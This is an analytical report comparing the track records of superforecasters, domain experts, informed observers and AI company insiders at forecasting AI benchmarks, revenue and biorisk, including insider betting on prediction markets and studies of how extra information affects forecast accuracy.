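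All six results agree, but they come from only two fields. If experts in any field were equally likely to be more or less hopeful than superforecasters, they would be more hopeful in both fields one time in four. The AI experts and climate experts were also mostly different people, so they may have been more hopeful for different reasons. AI specialists may understand their subject well, while climate specialists may be too attached to theirs.

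Drug discovery may provide a better test, because experts in that field expect less progress than superforecasters do. In a 2025 survey by the same institute, experts predicted that drugs discovered by AI would make up 25 percent of US sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, while superforecasters predicted 45 percent. If the experts turn out to be closer, optimism can't explain their accuracy.

### The result over all 38 questions

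Over the full set of questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, about the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100 people.

Both groups scored far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the bottom 3 percent of the tournament's participants. Professional knowledge and forecasting skill each seem to have improved accuracy a lot, and neither clearly helped more.

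Yet individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to assume the recent rate of change would continue (trend extrapolation). The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, departing from these rules usually makes a forecast less accurate.

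The mix of questions therefore affects what the tie means. If expecting little to happen was a good strategy on most of the 38 questions, the set favoured the habits that superforecasters are known for, and the experts still matched them. With more questions about fast-moving technology, the experts might have come out ahead, as they did on AI, or behind, if the technology fell short of expectations.

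Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from 50th place out of 100 to 16th. The largest gap between groups was less than a fifth of that. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they were not more accurate than extrapolating trends.

Someone with a fixed budget would therefore have gained more by asking several people, whether superforecasters or specialists, than by working out which group to ask. Asking several people wouldn't have corrected the AI forecasts, though, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

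### A larger panel

In 2025 the institute began a second comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The 2022 tournament must have had far fewer AI specialists, since its 80 experts were spread over several kinds of risk.

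In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 69 percent of the questions where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26 percent and more on 4 percent. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would make 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8 percent.

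Experts from different professions barely differed in their forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between professions were statistically significant, or 7.8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Industry professionals were not noticeably more optimistic than economists. These results suggest that a person's profession is a weak predictor of what they expect from AI. They don't test the value of confidential information, since only 20 of the industry professionals worked for one of five leading AI companies.

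In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. FutureSearch and Lifland disagreed in much the same way after studying the same models.

### How the groups changed in 2026

In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Answers used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average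 rose about twice as much, and the gap between the groups roughly halved.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The same survey asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

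Superforecasters aren't consistently less worried about AI than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent. Such an event would be far smaller than extinction, so a forecaster could consider it likely and still think the risk of extinction is very low.

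These changes fit better with superforecasters having started from older facts and then caught up than with experts simply being hopeful and superforecasters sceptical. But the two groups may have converged on the wrong answer.

### The panel's first scored forecasts

No published ranking yet seems to compare the accuracy of the panel's experts and superforecasters. A few outcomes are known, but in those people again expected too little.

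One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent within a few weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

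That makes the error sound larger than it was. A commenter on the post pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems, so they missed by about three.

Another question was about time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, the best time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

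The year isn't over, but all three medians will almost certainly prove too low. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a time horizon grows from 3.1 hours to 3.5 in less than three weeks. The superforecasters' median was a tenth of an hour higher than the experts', which is too small a difference to show that they forecast better.

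For *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

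A 60 percent forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. The most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 81 percent, for a score of 0.04 or better, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30 percent or less, for a score of 0.49 or worse. But scoring only the 2040 forecast does not account for how early the proof came, so a person who expected it in 2039 could get the same score as one who expected it in 2026.

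Other outcomes depend on a question's exact wording, so a forecaster can understand the politics and still lose points. In the May and June survey, both groups gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

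Some of the broadest questions will be hard to score because the panel will decide the answer. One asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first presented the answers as probabilities of each scenario, then revised its wording after critics objected. A panellist could be sure that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23 percent of the panel to say that it was. The AGI question also depends on whether most panellists agree that AGI exists.

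The latest survey found for this report, from June and July 2026, provides little evidence about short-term forecasts because its questions on health, economic growth and happiness mostly concern outcomes decades away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both said US chatbot users would need to be paid about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026.

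### Test scores and practical help in biology

Forecasts about AI and biology have been wrong in both directions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most predicted that it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

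The mistake mattered because the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, but at 1.5 percent if AI reached that level on the test. Experts who expected this increase, but not until the 2030s, did not realize that AI was about to reach that level.

An AI model that does well on a test may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, studied whether AI helps beginners in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Half the novices could use the internet and several AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

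Only 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (about five). Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
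|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Superforecasters were closest on both success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. A third of the superforecasters were among the 15 most accurate people in the survey, compared with a sixth of the biosecurity experts and none of the virologists. With such small groups, the differences between the medians were not statistically significant.

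Superforecasters were hardly better than the virologists at predicting the effect of AI itself (last column). They expected AI to add 8 percentage points to the success rate, while the virologists expected 10. In relative terms the superforecasters expected a larger effect, because they thought AI would double the success rate and the virologists thought it would raise the rate by a third. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do without AI. Perhaps they were picturing their own students, who can ask a supervisor for help, whereas participants in the trial received minimal instruction.

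AI may still have helped the novices in the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) reports that the AI group had higher success rates on four of five tasks and probably got further through the intermediate steps. Combining the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The forecasters were right to think AI might help a little, but their estimates were far too high. In a group this size, the overall median of 27 percent would have meant about 21 successes instead of four.

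A writer for METR (2026) who worked on the trial points out that o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anyone who took that score as a measure of practical help would have expected much more from the trial. This supports Birnbaum's reply to Larsen that skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to forecasting AI's effects. It also means that people can underestimate how soon AI will gain new abilities and still expect results from those abilities too early.

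Models have improved a great deal since then. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI-assisted group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent with 2030 models. Those forecasts may be too low if they gave too much weight to the disappointing result.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose views on extinction to trust. But the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the biology survey too, the most accurate forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was similar to everyone else's, at 0.18 percent against 0.3 percent.

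One reason may be that people who disagree about the distant future often agree about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. If worried and unworried people give similar answers about next year's test scores, we can't use those scores to judge which group is right about 2100.

The groups differ much more on questions with later dates. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, while experts gave 16 percent. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

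A question due in 2030 may provide an earlier test. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. If Bostrom says so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, more than any of the four AI results did. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91), because both groups thought this outcome likely.

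## How well-informed observers and company insiders have done on AI

People who follow AI closely predicted most benchmark scores for 2025 well, but expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. They were entrants in the competition Larsen cited, a survey by the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, a website that explains AI. Most were neither senior researchers nor forecasters with a proven record, so they are the closest available stand-in for the well-informed generalist. Company insiders know more, and some seem to have made money from what they know, but the clearest cases involve things their employers were about to do, such as releasing a model that week.

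### The survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers advertised it on X, in a newsletter and through their own contacts. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 73 percent of respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80 percent of those had five years or less. About 58 percent of all respondents therefore had five years of experience or less, and about 15 percent had more.

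The organisers gave everyone a briefing on each question, including the best score so far and how well people do on the same test.

| Test | What it involves | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
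| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest error, on Cybench, came partly from an outdated figure. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35 percent because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45 percent. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Added to the correct figure, that gain would have given a forecast of 72 percent and halved the error. Epoch AI also found that many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, which someone inside a company might have known was wrong.

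Respondents did less well on questions about AI's dangers and its place in public life. They gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cyberattacks, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, which the organisers had expected to remove after OpenAI changed its rating system. The median respondent also predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

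Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came 3rd of the 413 people ranked, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff also did well, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen's result gives some support to his view that specialists can forecast AI well. But the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names, and people who did badly had less reason to agree.

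The survey covers a single year, and no group of superforecasters or senior researchers answered the same questions with the same briefing. Respondents also chose to take part, and they held unusual views. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad results from such machines above 10 percent. They may simply have been lucky that 2025 was a year of fast progress. However, respondents who expected these machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, so optimism alone probably doesn't explain the results.

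### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error may have come from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was $0.9 billion, so the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion.

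We can estimate how much the old figure mattered by assuming that respondents multiplied the figure they saw by the growth they expected. The calculations in this subsection are ours, except those attributed to Epoch AI.

- The median implies growth of 16 / 4.7 ≈ 3.4 times.
- The same growth from the right starting figure gives 6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion.
- The old figure's share of the error, in logarithms, is ln(6.4 / 4.7) / ln(30.4 / 16) ≈ 0.31 / 0.64 ≈ 48 percent.

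Logarithms suit this case because growth multiplies. In dollars, the old figure explains $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error, or 40 percent.

But respondents may have noticed that OpenAI's figure was from August and allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. Growing from $4.7 billion to $16 billion in 16 months means multiplying by about 2.5 a year. That fits the written explanations better, since Epoch AI says many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple each year. Multiplying the correct $6.4 billion by 2.5 also gives $16 billion, so if respondents did allow for 16 months, the old figure caused none of the error.

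The old figure therefore explains between none and half of the miss, and expecting too little growth explains the rest. Expecting too little growth wasn't entirely bad judgement, because even a very good forecaster couldn't have been sure that revenue would grow almost fivefold. Respondents were too confident, though. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer, but only 58 percent of the revenue ranges contained it. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent did.

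The briefing also included a forecast from OpenAI that would have helped, which projected total revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. If OpenAI's annualized revenue began the year at $5.5 billion and rose in a straight line, it would have to reach $17.7 billion by December to produce that total. This is more than the median respondent expected from all three companies together. Starting from the older figure of $3.6 billion would make the required December figure even higher. Respondents may not have worked this out, or they may have dismissed the projection as hype, in which case they were too suspicious of the insiders.

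### What one release changed

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent to 24 percent. That was already higher than early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Even someone who had studied AI for years could have forecast poorly because they answered three weeks before the announcement.

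Of the 413 people in the AI Futures Project's rankings, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Larsen was 16th overall and 14th among late respondents, so only two of the top 16 had answered early, compared with about five if timing made no difference. Kokotajlo, who answered early, ranked below 12 percent of the late respondents but only 5 percent of the other early ones. Late answers seem to have been better, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the gap among the top 16 could be chance.

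OpenAI's employees presumably knew o3's scores before the public did. An employee forecasting in early December could have used them, which might have made their FrontierMath forecast 20 points more accurate. This is about as much as private information on AI progress can help, because the undisclosed scores showed a large and unexpected jump in what models could do.

Even so, the new information led many people to forecast too high. The 24 percent came from OpenAI's own testing, and the highest score Epoch AI later recorded for o3 was 18.7 percent. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, and the employee who wrote Epoch AI's analysis knew how hard the problems were. But in May 2025 this employee expected the year's best score to be clearly above 50 percent and thought even 75 percent was a reasonable forecast, which they now blame partly on reacting too strongly to o3. The median survey respondent,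 who knew much less about the test, was almost exactly right.

### Observers with longer records

The organisers ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January, but they don't seem to have published any results yet. Cotra was one of the most accurate forecasters of 2025, though still too cautious, and she has scored some of her 2026 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She made them in mid-January, and by early March her forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete was clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By August she thought this prediction had failed too, though on a closer look the case was less clear.

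An earlier jump in AI benchmark scores surprised both superforecasters and a machine learning professor. In 2021 the professor, Jacob Steinhardt, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They expected 13 percent on MATH by June 2022, and the best model got 50 percent. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score, according to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence. After seeing how badly the first forecasts did, he made much better ones for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the range he had given, and the MMLU result at the 66th.

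The annual State of AI Report has the longest record of this kind. Its writers make about ten yes-or-no predictions each year and grade them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Giving half credit for the partly correct ones, they scored 75 percent on industry topics such as products and company behaviour, 63 percent on research, and 38 percent on both geopolitics and investment. (The topic scores leave out the 2025 predictions.)

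Knowing the AI industry well seems to have helped most in predicting the industry itself, and less in predicting governments and financial deals. But the writers grade their own predictions and choose what to predict, so some topics may have had easier questions. They also give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether a wrong prediction was made confidently or as a long shot.

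Many of the misses came from expecting things too soon. In 2023 the writers predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this wrong a year later, though they say it has since come true. Cotra made a similar prediction in 2023 but set the deadline at 2025. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost less than $200 million.

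### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
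| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Published AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

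The first two forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The mathematics forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Company leaders mostly made their predictions in speeches and interviews, in their own words and on subjects they chose, so their ranking is less certain than the other groups'.

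Todd also selected the forecasts after many of the outcomes were known, and progress was unusually fast in that period, which favours optimists just as the AI questions in the 2022 tournament did. The ranking doesn't hold for everything. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment so far. Even *AI 2027*, which was far too low on revenue, overestimated the overall pace of progress, which has been 70 to 90 percent of what it described.

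Todd, who is close to being a well-informed generalist, was more optimistic than most panellists. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He blames two mistakes in particular. First, after progress sped up in 2024, he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was partly a lack of information, since an insider might have had better grounds to think the faster trend would last. Second, he failed to see that, at low scores, going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. That was a mistake of judgement, which secret information wouldn't have fixed.

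Todd's worst forecast was on mathematics. He gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by December 2027, which now has a Brier score of about 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt is well connected and not a mathematician, so he is a fairly good example of a well-informed generalist. But many well-connected people make predictions about AI, so it's easy to find one afterwards who was right.

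### Company leaders' predictions

Leaders of AI companies have the access that Todd lacks, but they benefit from making progress sound fast because that attracts investors, employees and customers. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from the rest of its rhetoric.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end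 of 2025.

This looks much worse than Todd's verdict that leaders were only a little too optimistic, partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. The ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Todd's rule of thumb is that things company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. A delay of up to a year is small for someone planning a career, but it means that events took up to three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio held over longer periods, something predicted to take five years might take 15.

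Amodei's prediction about code may also show how access can mislead. By January 2026 he was saying that engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code and only edited what Claude produced, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). His forecast was wrong for the world as a whole but may have been close to the truth at his own company. Someone who sees a new tool change their own workplace can easily underestimate how long other workplaces will take to adopt it.

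At the same event, Amodei said that models might be six to 12 months away from doing all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. The 12 months end in January 2027, but "might" makes the prediction almost impossible to score. If he meant a 30 percent chance, he could be well calibrated even if the prediction doesn't come true. In 2025, he also predicted that Anthropic would have a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline hasn't passed either.

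Companies' private revenue forecasts have been too low. Anthropic's base case for 2026 was $20 billion, less than a third of what Todd says it was earning by September. Its leaders, who were too optimistic about AI in public, were too pessimistic about revenue in their own plans. Both errors fit their incentives, since bold claims attract attention and missing a budget is embarrassing. A generalist with access to the company's files would have to correct for both.

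Employees also disagree with each other. According to thezvi, in *AI #191*, 58 percent of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027. Thezvi thinks the figure should be above 95 percent, since such a discovery is clearly more likely than not. Some employees see more than others, but all of them work close to the models, and about two in five still didn't share the majority's expectation.

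### Betting on release dates

Prediction markets give some idea of how well insiders can forecast when they can bet anonymously for money. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

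Others bet far more on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser. Thirteen accounts with no previous activity staked $309,486 in total, or about $24,000 each, Gizmodo reports in *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. All 13 were created within 40 hours of the public unveiling. The figures come from Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 suspicious bets on OpenAI's activities by 60 accounts since March 2023.

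OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It hasn't said what the employee bet on, so we can't link the firing to any of the suspicious accounts. Unusual Whales looks at signs such as an account's age, trading history and bet sizes, which don't reveal who the owner works for. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts will also find some that were just lucky. Luck could explain four people winning a few thousand dollars each, but is a less convincing explanation for 13 new accounts making large bets on the same date.

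The best-documented case involves Google. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that an account called AlphaRacoon made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model. The account then got 22 out of 23 bets right on which names would appear in Google's list of the year's top searches. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer over the search bets, which they say made more than $1.2 million (Associated Press, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, 2026). The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

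If the suspicions are right, access to inside information helped much more than forecasting skill on these questions. An outsider whose best estimate from public information is a 40 percent chance of a release this week has an expected Brier score of 0.24, which more careful use of base rates would not improve. An employee who has seen the launch plan might say 98 percent and have an expected score of 0.02.

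But the company has already made the decision, so the employee is reporting a plan more than predicting. Knowing that GPT-5.2 would come out on a Thursday does not help predict how good models will be a year later. Nobody seems to have found a similar run of winning bets on such long-range questions, though markets on distant events also attract less money and tie it up for longer.

Outsiders can sometimes benefit from insiders' information, because a large bet on a prediction market moves the price, which anyone can see. That may not last much longer, because Polymarket now forbids trading on confidential information. However, Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and other organisations and found that few had explicit rules about prediction markets.

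The Google case also suggests that inside information can take a long time to become decisive. According to prosecutors, the engineer first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most searched person of 2025, even though he had access to Google's internal data. He placed new bets only when that data showed the singer D4vd, the eventual winner, in the lead.

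## What extra information does to the same forecaster

Extra information almost always makes people more confident, but it makes them more accurate only under some conditions. In two classic experiments, psychologists given far more information about a case and horse-racing experts given far more about a race predicted hardly any better. Language models forecast much better when they can search the news, especially if their knowledge is out of date. These before-and-after studies are the most direct evidence of how much access helps, because the forecaster's skill stays the same.

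### Clinicians and handicappers

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight clinical psychologists and 24 students, a young man's case history to read in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how confident they were. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20 percent right. The readers got 26 percent right after the first stage, a short paragraph, and 28 percent after the last. Their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. Collins notes in *Additional information*, a textbook chapter on decision-making, that accuracy quickly reached a ceiling.

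In 1973, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a similar study to a meeting of financial researchers, in a talk published as *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races, chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most like to have from a list of 88 about horses' past performances. They then predicted a series of races with five facts about each horse, and revised their predictions as Slovic gave them more. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would pick the winner 10 percent of the time.

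The last column of the table is the (q − p)² term of the expected Brier score, calculated from the group averages. It measures how much overconfidence worsened the score, and the real effect was probably larger because individuals differ from the average.

| | Correct | Average confidence | Cost of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp's readers, first stage | 26% | 33% | 0.005 |
| Oskamp's readers, last stage | 28% | 53% | 0.063 |
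| Handicappers, 5 facts | 17% | 19% | less than 0.001 |
| Handicappers, 10 facts | 17% | 24% | 0.005 |
| Handicappers, 40 facts | 17% | over 30% | over 0.017 |

With five facts, the handicappers estimated their own accuracy almost exactly. With 40, they picked no more winners and no longer estimated their accuracy well. If they had been giving probabilities graded by Brier score, they would have scored better with five facts than with 40.

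Although average accuracy stayed flat, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more facts, two improved and three stayed about the same, according to an extract from Slovic's talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020). Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. The more facts they had, the more their second ranking differed from their first.

That inconsistency is noise in the sense used by Satopää and colleagues, and their model shows how it can cancel out the benefit of new information. A forecaster with information γ = 0.50 and noise δ = 0.20, answering questions with a base rate of 50 percent, has an expected Brier score of 0.198. New material that raises γ to 0.55 without adding noise improves the score to 0.190. If the material also raises δ to 0.26, the improvement disappears, and if it raises δ to 0.30, the score is 0.203, worse than without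 the material.

Slovic's study is limited in what it can show about secret information, though, because the handicappers got the facts they considered most useful first. The later facts were bound to add less, and many probably repeated what the first five had already shown. Someone outside a company, by contrast, may be missing the most important fact.

Later studies found much the same pattern. In three experiments reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008), extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. In one experiment, college football experts predicted games without knowing which teams were playing (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident, if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use.

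Extra information can make forecasts worse. Collins reports that people predicting professional basketball games from statistics became less accurate when they also learned the teams' names. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes an experiment in which fans bet real money and earned less when they knew the names, but still believed that knowing them helped. Perhaps familiar names remind people of their opinions about the teams, and they then give less weight to the more useful statistics.

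### When more information helped

In a 1986 experiment, people predicted a set of similar quantities, and some gave a range that they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. With more information, their predictions became more accurate and their ranges wider. The ranges were still too narrow on the whole, but extra information made people less overconfident, whereas it had made the handicappers more overconfident.

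*The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013) describes experiments that varied how much control people had over the amount of information they collected before making an estimate. Of the traits measured, only actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, predicted accuracy. Open-minded people did better because they collected more information, which, according to the paper, helps only if the available information is predictive.

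The five intelligence analysts in Stastny and Lehner's study also forecast better after reading specialists' reports. They had an easier task than the handicappers, because the specialists had already sorted the important evidence from the rest.

The studies with good results seem to differ from the others mainly in how easily people could tell how much the new information mattered. People who predict many similar quantities can learn how much weight to give a clue, and specialists explain in their reports why a fact matters. Oskamp's readers had neither kind of help and had to guess what a man's childhood implied about his later behaviour.

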